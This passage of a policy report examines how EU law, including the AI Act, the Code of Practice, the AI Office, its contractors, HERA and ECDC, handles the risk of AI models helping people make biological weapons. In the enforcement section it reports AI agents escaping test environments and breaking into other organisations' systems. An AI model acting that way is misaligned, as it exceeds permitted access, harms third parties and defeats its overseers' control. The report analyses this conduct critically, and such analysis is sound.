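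The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that training on this scale takes considerable planning, so the company will often know before training ends. It can then try to show that its model does not present systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

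Computation is a poor guide to biological danger. In the example, 500 billion tokens of poetry would have had the same legal effect as the scientific papers. A smaller model trained on better-chosen biological texts might be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commission could designate that model, but only if it knew about it.

The threshold may also cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced alongside the Code (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold without rewriting the whole Act, but had not done so by 27 July 2026.

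### Where the Act mentions CBRN risk

The AI Act refers to CBRN risk in recital 110, which gives examples of the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. One example is making it easier to develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Recitals, which introduce an EU law, explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.

The binding definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security, among other things, if that harm can spread at scale. It does not mention weapons, but a developer would struggle to argue that an epidemic falls outside it. The recital's weak legal status therefore matters less than it might seem.

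A developer would have a better argument under another part of the definition, which requires the risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. If an older model that anyone can download already gave beginners the same help with viruses, the developer could argue that its new model added no systemic risk. The Commission would then need evidence that the new model was significantly more helpful, and that uplift is difficult to measure.

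### The developer's legal duties

A company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful results from the model. Cybersecurity matters for biological risk because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters and account checks.

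These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk, even though the Act exempts other free and open-source models from some paperwork. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left Article 51 unchanged and did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. It did postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate legal class, to December 2027 or August 2028 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

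### How the Code of Practice treats biological risk

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Every company that signs up to its safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The definition therefore covers a model that makes a trained team more dangerous as well as one that helps beginners. It also covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it, so a developer must test more than whether its model knows dangerous facts.

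A developer must write scenarios describing how the harm could come about. For biology, one scenario might involve a beginner who needs help with failed experiments, and another might involve experienced scientists who use AI agents to save time. The Code leaves the number and detail of scenarios to the developer. This choice matters a great deal because the tests must match the skill of the people in the scenarios at getting the most out of a model, so a developer that considers only unskilled beginners could make its tests too weak.

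The Code lists question sets, practical tasks, attempts to defeat safeguards and human uplift studies as possible test methods. It also allows harmless substitutes for tests that would involve classified material. Test teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is enough for written tests but about half the length of the eight-week American laboratory trial.

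The developer divides the risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must outline the protections needed at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts would help anyone planning vaccines or disease surveillance, which can take years.

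Two companies could set different thresholds for stronger safeguards and both comply with the Code, if they justified their choices and left a suitable safety margin for error. For example, one might require stronger safeguards when a model doubles beginners' chances of completing a laboratory task compared with internet search, and the other when a model triples them. A model that multiplied the chances by 2.5 would then need stronger safeguards only at the first company.

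If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It could, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data, filter answers, or limit access to vetted users. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine, though it says these methods take more work.

**External evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process. Developers are also exempt if they search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find no one qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. They might use this exemption more often for biology than for cyber security, because few people understand both virology and AI.

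AISI could probably act as an external evaluator, since it has the expertise and does not depend financially on the developers whose models it tests. The developer would then have to include any available AISI report in its report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allowed. British test results could reach the AI Office this way, but it is unclear whether any have.

### What the AI Office learns before a release

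A company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, how it tested the model and, where it has human scores, how the model's scores compare with them. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which a biologist could use to check whether the company's graders had recognised dangerous answers.

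The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The company can send the full version up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, but this need not contain the detailed test results. In the hypothetical case, the AI Office might first read about the study of beginners three weeks after the public began using the model.

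The company must give the AI Office an unredacted report except where national security laws require redactions. This exception is especially important for biological risk because an American company that had tested its model with classified help from the US government might have to remove the results that would most worry European officials. The Code does not explain how the AI Office should judge a report redacted in this way.

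Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have good reason to doubt that the risk is still acceptable. A new way to bypass the biological safeguards could be such a reason. Companies must also publish summaries when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

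### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code adds deadlines, as Zacherl's copy shows:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
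| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Suppose an engineered virus kills someone on 1 March. Police arrest a suspect on 1 April, find conversations with a model on the suspect's computer, and tell the developer the next day. The report is due by 12 April, six weeks after the death. Health agencies would have been dealing with the outbreak for weeks by then, although details of what the model told the suspect might still help them.

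The Code gives a company ten days to report a death, which is too long when a disease may still be spreading. Oddly, this is twice as long as it allows for reporting a cyber breach. The deadlines are maximums, so a responsible company could call the authorities at once, but the Code would be better with a shorter limit for suspected biological attacks. The reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to the national authorities responsible for the AI Act, which are not usually health agencies.

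The deadlines do not apply to an attempt that harms nobody, which the Code calls a "near miss". The developer may still have to update its Model Report if the attempt casts doubt on its earlier assessment. The five suspicious cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 would probably not have counted as serious incidents, because there is no public evidence that anyone was harmed. Europe therefore shares part of Britain's problem, because the clearest duty to warn begins after harm has occurred.

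### Who has signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that matters for biological risk. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

The list of signatories may have changed since. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant companies have signed, but does not name them. No Chinese companies were on the first list, which is a particular concern for biological risk because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Those companies must still obey the Act if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, but they have not promised to use the Code's tiers, external evaluators or deadlines.

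### What the AI Office can do

These are the main powers, with examples of how the AI Office could use them in a biological case:

| Power | Article of the Act | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Obtain the full results of a study with beginners |
| Evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts | 92 | Test its biological abilities with the safeguards removed |
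| Require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | Limit laboratory help to vetted scientists |
| Impose a fine | 101 | Penalise a company that refuses access or neglects its duties |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

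The Commission's detailed rules for evaluations, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can ask the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. Switching off logging is useful in biology because the evaluators' questions may show which obstacles officials consider most important to an attacker.

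The Commission can choose independent experts through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous twelve months. This check is sensible, but it could make recruitment harder if most people who know how to test models for biological risk have worked for developers.

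If there is an urgent threat of serious harm to health, the Commission can also order temporary measures before it opens a formal case, including measures to keep a model off the market. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, but releasing a model without properly reducing a serious biological risk could itself be a breach.

In the hypothetical case, the Commission could use this power to order the developer to delay, while British ministers could only ask. But the AI Office would need to know about the result in time, and the developer would not have to submit its report until launch day. The office would learn from the required notification that a powerful model was coming, but not that it helped beginners with viruses. The office could reduce this problem by routinely asking for biological test results a few weeks before each major release. Early warning matters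 most for open-weight models, because a recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The European Commission intends to hold private talks with developers first, and to use its formal powers when these are not enough. It calls the talks "technical compliance dialogues" in its explanation of the new powers. The AI Office could therefore have persuaded a company to strengthen its biological safeguards without anyone outside the talks knowing.

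The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cyber security, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. Those questions could have covered biology, but the Commission has not published them.

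The best-known cases involve AI agents. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office decided these were insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office later asked for more, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

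A Commission spokesperson has warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (full statement in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. But it said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

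No publicly reported use of these powers has specifically concerned biological risk. No public report describes the AI Office using them to evaluate a model's biological abilities or to order a company to reduce a CBRN risk. The Office has had the powers for only four months, so the lack of reports does not show that it is ignoring the subject.

The agent cases could still affect biological risk. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act exempts research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*; Stanciuc). If the exemption proves broad, a company might be able to keep a model with dangerous biological abilities for internal use without the scrutiny applied to models sold in the EU. The company would have to comply before selling the model there, but a thief or dishonest employee could misuse it before then.

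The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a year earlier. An employee who believes managers have played down a worrying virology result could use it to warn the office before the Model Report is due.

### Arguments about the rules

Many critics object that developers set their own thresholds. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to decide that the risk is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

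Defenders of the Code can reply that no government has an agreed scientific threshold to impose. A fixed number might also soon become obsolete, or encourage companies to design models that score just below it. The Code requires developers to justify their tiers, add a safety margin and let outsiders test the model, and the AI Office can then challenge the result.

That is a reasonable defence only if the office can tell when a company's biological judgement is wrong. It could make this easier by publishing a few examples of results it would normally consider unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Companies could still choose their own tests but would find it harder to defend a very permissive threshold.

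The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so the Code being voluntary is a less serious weakness than it sounds. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it evaluates its models and reduces their risks, and signing does not prove that a company complies. But the AI Office would find it harder to enforce the Act against a company that has not signed. For example, it would first have to argue about how soon "without undue delay" requires the company to report a death, whereas a signatory has already accepted a ten-day limit.

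Developers, by contrast, say the rules are too heavy. Google said in 2025 that it would sign the Code but warned that the regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Laboratory studies are expensive, and delaying a release can cost far more.

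The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports, and a company need not repeat the full process for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. For the largest developers, the cost of biological tests is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, and they do many of these tests anyway. The requirements are harder to justify for a small company whose model was trained with barely more than 10^25 operations and is much less capable than the best models. The Commission could raise the threshold to exempt such companies, and still designate any model below it that did unusually well on biological tests.

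## Where the EU AI Office gets its biological expertise

The AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but it needs people who understand biology to tell whether the developer has interpreted them correctly. It can get this advice from five sources: its own safety unit, contractors, a panel of independent scientists, the Commission's research service and AI institutes in other countries. Most of the publicly visible biological expertise comes from the contractors.

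### The office's own staff

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, but did not say how many were biologists. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cyber security, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

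The office also gets help on cyber risks from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen mentioned no similar help from a health agency, but her omission is only weak evidence that none exists, because the question was about Mythos and the office's technical capacity in general.

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 more posts at the AI Office in 2027, if the budget allows. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten specialisms for technologists. One covers experts in particular risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control, so the Commission could fill every post without hiring a biologist.

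Recruits must be EU citizens, and they start on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years in total. The office could hire a Polish virologist who has spent a career in Boston, but not an American colleague. AISI's biology team is limited instead by security checks that normally require years of residence in Britain.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that recruitment took several months and some candidates accepted other jobs while waiting. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed. Friederike Grosse-Holz, who co-wrote AISI's account of how it develops and marks its question sets, joined the office's safety unit, but at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in the same year.

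The AI Office's safety unit had no head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who has worked in digital policy for two decades, took the job. The office still lacked a lead scientific adviser then, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### The CBRN contract

In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts to provide technical help on AI safety. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider harms to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The estimated total was €9.08 million in an early announcement, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and €9.33 million in the published call, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a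 listing on a Romanian procurement site.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) gives these roles:

| Organisation | Position | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety research and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
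| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building evaluations |

The work will last three years and start with workshops where the contractors and the AI Office build a risk model, which divides the path to an attack into parts and estimates each one. Suppose 20 groups would attempt a biological attack over ten years, each with a 1% chance of success using internet search. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If an AI model raised each group's chance to 3%, the expected number would be 0.6. Officials could then decide how large an increase they would tolerate, and the contractors could estimate a threshold, meaning the test score that would indicate an increase of that size.

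The Commission wants the thresholds to guide its own testing, so developers would not have to adopt them. They could still be useful, because under the Code of Practice each developer sets its own limits, and the office has no published standard of its own to compare them with.

The contractors must also supply the tests. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, some will be existing public tests and others will be new ones that only the Commission can see. Keeping tests private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions or filter its answers to them. The contractors will write a standard procedure and reporting template, brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out more complex work on demand, including uplift studies.

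SecureBio has the main biological role. It will adapt established tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss, according to SecureBio (2026). It will also give the tests to human experts for comparison.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, had already hired SecureBio for similar work. This should make European and American results easier to compare, but if SecureBio overlooks a threat, both governments could overlook it too. In August 2025 the American government spread some of its work more widely through agreements with five organisations, worth up to $3 million in total, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025).

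Two web searches found no award notice for the European contract, and the public announcements do not include its value. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.55 million, or just over €500,000 a year. That would pay for a few specialists and some computer-based tests, but probably not for regular laboratory trials with over a hundred volunteers.

A search found no published results from the CBRN lot. This is unsurprising, since the consortium announced its selection only in February 2026 and the new tests are meant to be private. The Commission could still safely publish a general description of the thresholds so that outside biologists could challenge them.

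### The scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms.

Applicants to the scientific panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists misuse as one of these areas, including CBRN risks and risks to public health. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list.

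At least two of the members the European Commission lists, Jassi Pannu and Cassidy Nelson, specialise in biosecurity. Pannu is Canadian and Nelson is Australian, so they hold two of the 12 places open to people from the rest of the world. Two specialists can advise well on whether a test is sensible, but they cannot cover the whole field in depth.

A panel member cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one, and must publicly declare interests from the past five years. There is no similar ban on working for the AI Office's own contractors. The panel includes Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Both have relevant knowledge, and their membership breaks no rule. But if the office asked the panel to review the CBRN consortium's tests, they should not take part in the review. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, which jointly run the panel's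 secretariat, are responsible for managing such conflicts.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and it must give reasons and evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half the panel, or 31 people when it is full, to approve the alert.

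The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The panel may also need information that only the developer has. The member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand it, but needs the support of a third of the panel (20 people). The office then has another two weeks to decide and can refuse. If it agrees and the developer complies, only the leading member and the two colleagues assisting may see the documents, so most of those voting on an alert might have to rely on their summary.

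In the hypothetical case, release is only a month away, so these steps could easily take too long. The panel could also miss the problem, because it does not automatically receive confidential test results. An alert would be more useful for a model that is already available and does unusually well on biological tasks, but used too little computation to enter the systemic-risk class automatically. A scientist outside government might well notice such a model before the AI Office did.

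The panel's best-documented work so far concerns risks other than biological ones. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI.

### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's own scientific service. Its published work for the AI Office is mostly about how to measure AI and could help the office decide which biological tests are worth doing.

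In February 2026, nine AI Office staff and two researchers from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a paper in *Science* on how much testing the law can reasonably require. According to the JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026), they ask whether a test provides enough information about the risk, whether an easier test could provide as much, and whether the information is worth the burden. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not official policy.

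It seems sensible to give models written tests before laboratory trials. A laboratory trial is hard to justify for a model that fails simple written questions about experiments, but it may be worth the expense for one that outscores virologists.

The JRC also commissions outside studies. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposed judging models by safety tests as well as capability measures, and included CBRN among the risks to cover. This approach could identify dangerous models better than counting training operations, if good biological tests exist.

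### AI institutes in other countries

The AI Office meets AISI and CAISI in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. Its other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Britain coordinates the network, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

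The AI Office coordinated a statement on risk assessment with Britain, which the network was due to endorse at its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The statement dealt with general principles, such as making results reproducible.

The network has since run joint tests, but the published topics do not include biology. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one exercise that examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. This is somewhat relevant to biological risk, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. The same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information,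 fraud and cyber security.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, on automated evaluation. The guide covers how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model and compare results, all of which apply to biology. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argued at about the same time that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material such as CBRN test data. If members exchange biological tests, they would therefore probably do so privately.

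AISI's biological results would be more useful to the AI Office than another general guide. AISI has tested far more models for biological risk than the office is known to have tested, but it promises developers confidentiality. The two could agree in advance that AISI will ask each developer for permission to share serious biological findings with the office. A developer might refuse because the office, unlike AISI, can fine it.

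### Health agencies and biodefence laboratories

The tender notice, the panel's rules and the 2026 job advertisement give no role to HERA, ECDC or any national biodefence laboratory. The Commission has also set up an Advisory Forum on the AI Act, with permanent places for ENISA and the EU's fundamental rights agency. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), does not mention a place for ECDC.

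Scientists from these bodies could still contribute. HERA and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so their staff can talk to each other directly. A government virologist could join the scientific panel, but only as an individual, not on behalf of a laboratory.

The panel can also hold hearings with outside organisations if at least three members ask for one. ECDC could use a hearing to explain how quickly European hospitals would notice an unusual infection. A hearing would be unsuitable for discussing weapons, because the Commission must publish the participants' names and the conclusions.

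### Contractors or permanent staff

Contractors can provide skills that the AI Office would struggle to recruit. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and includes specialists in virology, machine learning, software and policy. The office would need years to build a similar team through one-year posts, and could hire only EU citizens.

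The initial contracting took nearly seven months, from the call for bids to the consortium's announcement. But now that the contract exists, the office can order an urgent test without a new competition, which helps when a developer is about to release a model.

The largest weakness is probably the consortium's limited access to secret information. Nemesys Insights may know a good deal about CBRN threats, but national governments hold the most sensitive information and may be unwilling to share it with a consortium that includes an American non-profit. If that information showed that only two groups would attempt an attack, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the expected number of successful attacks would fall by 90%.

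The office may also lose expertise when the contract ends, which should be around early 2029. The Commission can keep the tests, but the people who know why they rejected a question or chose a threshold may have moved on. Some of the office's own staff will reach their six-year limit too.

Contractors may also be less independent of developers than they seem. Few organisations can test AI for biological risk, and developers can be valuable clients for them. A contractor that hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge that developer's model leniently. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing each contractor's financial links to developers, as it does for panel members, and by asking virologists outside the consortium to re-mark a sample of answers.

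Hiring contractors was the right way to start, because the AI Office needed tests sooner than it could recruit a team to write them. It now needs a few long-term biologists on staff who can tell when a contractor is wrong. It should also arrange for one or two national biodefence laboratories to review the risk model. Their scientists could say that an estimate looks much too high or too low without revealing the secret information behind that judgement.

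## What HERA and ECDC may do, and how the AI Office is linked to them

The AI Office gets most of its visible biological expertise from contractors, although the EU already has two health bodies, HERA and ECDC, whose staff work on dangerous diseases. Both could use an early warning about a dangerous AI model. But EU law defines their work in terms of diseases and medical supplies, so it is unclear what either may do about software.

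### What HERA may do

HERA's remit is limited to medical countermeasures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.9.2021 establishing the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority* (2021), it assesses threats and gathers intelligence "relevant to medical countermeasures", promotes research, and buys, distributes and stockpiles products. It may therefore ask whether Europe has a treatment for a virus that an AI model could help someone make, but it may not test the model or order the developer to change it.

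HERA can act before an outbreak. Its list of priority threats, as updated in 2024, covered emerging technologies as well as disease and CBRN releases, according to the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* (2025). AI models could come under emerging technologies, but the Commission did not say which technologies it meant.

The Commission published a newer list in January 2026, in its *Comprehensive 2025 Health Threat Prioritisation Assessment for medical countermeasures*. *EU Medical Countermeasures and Stockpiling Strategies* (2026), an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, gives the four priority areas as viruses that spread through the air or by contact, viruses carried by insects or animals, drug resistance, and threats related to armed conflict, including CBRN agents. Emerging technologies no longer have a separate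 heading. That may matter little for stockpiles, because the same antidote works whoever released the agent, but it matters more for intelligence, because none of the four headings would remind anyone to ask about AI. The Commission plans to update the assessment by 2027, which would be a good time for the AI Office to contribute.

In November 2026, HERA used the assessment to produce five "roadmaps". Each takes one threat as a prototype for a wider group. Pandemic influenza represents respiratory threats, Ebola and its relatives diseases that spread by direct contact, and dengue those that insects carry, according to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026) and the European Commission's *MCM Roadmaps*. The roadmaps list missing products and possible remedies but do not commit anyone to pay for them. Planning by group is sensible for deliberate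 threats too, because an attacker might choose a less familiar relative of a well-known virus. It would help less if someone used an AI model to alter a virus so that existing vaccines failed, and Europe would then need a new vaccine quickly.

The Commission pays €160 million a year to keep six vaccine plants on standby. They can make up to 325 million doses a year, enough for two doses each for just over a third of the EU's roughly 450 million people. By the end of 2024, the EU had also funded 13 stockpiling projects, mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. The stockpiles hold antidotes, antibiotics, vaccines and protective equipment for use when national supplies run out.

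HERA's strongest tools come from the European Union's emergency regulation of 2022. In a public health emergency, the Commission can propose special measures to secure supplies, and national ministers in the Council decide whether to activate them. A Health Crisis Board then coordinates the work, while HERA monitors stocks, factories and supply chains. The EU had never activated these measures by the Commission's review in March 2025. A worrying test result would not be enough to activate them, because they are for an emergency that has already begun.

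Politicians have disagreed about whether HERA should remain in the Commission. The European Parliament called for an independent agency, and in April 2024 proposed placing HERA under ECDC as a separate entity. Twelve national governments asked the Commission in February 2025 to keep the existing structure. In its review, the Commission agreed with them, arguing that a crisis demands fast decisions and that HERA can draw on the expertise of other departments. HERA was still a Commission department when it published the roadmaps. This arrangement is better for AI-enabled risk, because moving HERA to ECDC would have taken it out of the Commission, which supervises AI developers.

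### What ECDC may do

ECDC monitors and assesses infectious disease and supports the coordination of Europe's response. The EU strengthened its mandate in 2022, when it also adopted a new regulation on serious cross-border threats to health. Under that regulation, ECDC runs the EU's health alert system, its digital platform for disease surveillance, and a network of reference laboratories that help national laboratories agree on how to test for a disease. In a recognised emergency, ECDC can also send outbreak specialists through the EU Health Task Force.

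Every three years, ECDC assesses how well each country has prepared for public health emergencies. A government that receives recommendations has nine months to produce an action plan, and must give reasons for any recommendation it rejects. ECDC's *First public health emergency preparedness assessments across Europe* (2026) reported strong commitment but several problems shared by many countries. These assessments matter for AI-enabled risk because each country's hospitals and laboratories would be the first to deal with an attack, however well EU officials had understood the AI model involved.

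ECDC does not lead on every biological agent. If someone released a toxin unrelated to infectious disease, another body would normally assess the risk.

### How the health alert system works

Suppose hospitals in Lisbon and Madrid admit patients with the same severe, unfamiliar lung disease. The Portuguese or Spanish health authorities, or the Commission, would send an alert through the Early Warning and Response System, which connects national authorities with the Commission and ECDC.

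A threat must meet three conditions to trigger an alert. It must be unusual, dangerous, fast-growing or too large for one country to handle, or have the potential to become so. It must affect, or be able to affect, more than one member state. It must also need, or be likely to need, a coordinated European response. The authorities then share what they know, including the type and origin of the agent, the date and place of the incident, how it spreads, how to detect it, and whether they are short of medical supplies.

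The next step is a risk assessment, which the Commission provides if countries need one to coordinate their response, if national representatives ask for one, or on its own initiative. The body that carries it out depends on the threat:

| Threat | Who assesses the risk |
|---|---|
| Infectious or drug-resistant disease | ECDC |
| Illness of unknown origin | ECDC |
| Toxin unrelated to infectious disease | The European Food Safety Authority if its remit covers the case, otherwise usually the Commission |
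| Chemical release | The European Chemicals Agency, or another agency whose remit covers it |
| Any of these, if it comes from terrorism or crime | The same body, in cooperation with Europol, the EU's police agency |

Governments then consult each other in the Health Security Committee, which has one representative from each member state and a non-voting chair from the Commission. The committee coordinates national responses and public messages, and issues guidance. It tries to reach consensus, but can adopt guidance with the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 18 of the 27. A government that plans to introduce public health measures, such as closing schools, must consult the others first unless it has no time, but it still makes its own decision.

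If the disease keeps spreading, the Commission can recommend common measures or formally recognise a public health emergency, with advice from ECDC and a committee of independent experts. Recognition lets the EU use special rules on medicines and, with the Council's agreement, HERA's emergency tools.

### Who leads when a release may be deliberate

The regulation does not put anyone in overall charge of a suspected attack. ECDC would assess an infectious disease, with help from Europol if terrorists or criminals were responsible. The Health Security Committee would coordinate the medical response. National police and intelligence services would look for the attacker, because the EU treaties leave national security to each government. For a large attack, the Council also has political crisis arrangements to bring governments and EU institutions together.

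This division is workable, but it does not resolve a difficult conflict between doctors in neighbouring countries, who need to know quickly what to look for, and the police, who may want to say nothing until they have found the suspect. The regulation requires health authorities to share useful information promptly, including the agent's origin, but does not specify what they should do if a prosecutor objects.

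One provision could bring in the AI Office. During an assessment, the Commission must ensure that national authorities and the Health Security Committee receive information that may be relevant. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this duty appears to cover what it knows about a model the attacker used. But someone would first have to suspect that a model was involved.

### Whether a dangerous model could trigger an alert

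A dangerous model could arguably be treated as a health threat because the regulation allows alerts about something that "may cause" serious illness in more than one country, even if nobody is ill yet. A model that greatly helped beginners to make viruses might well meet that description, and it would certainly be available across borders.

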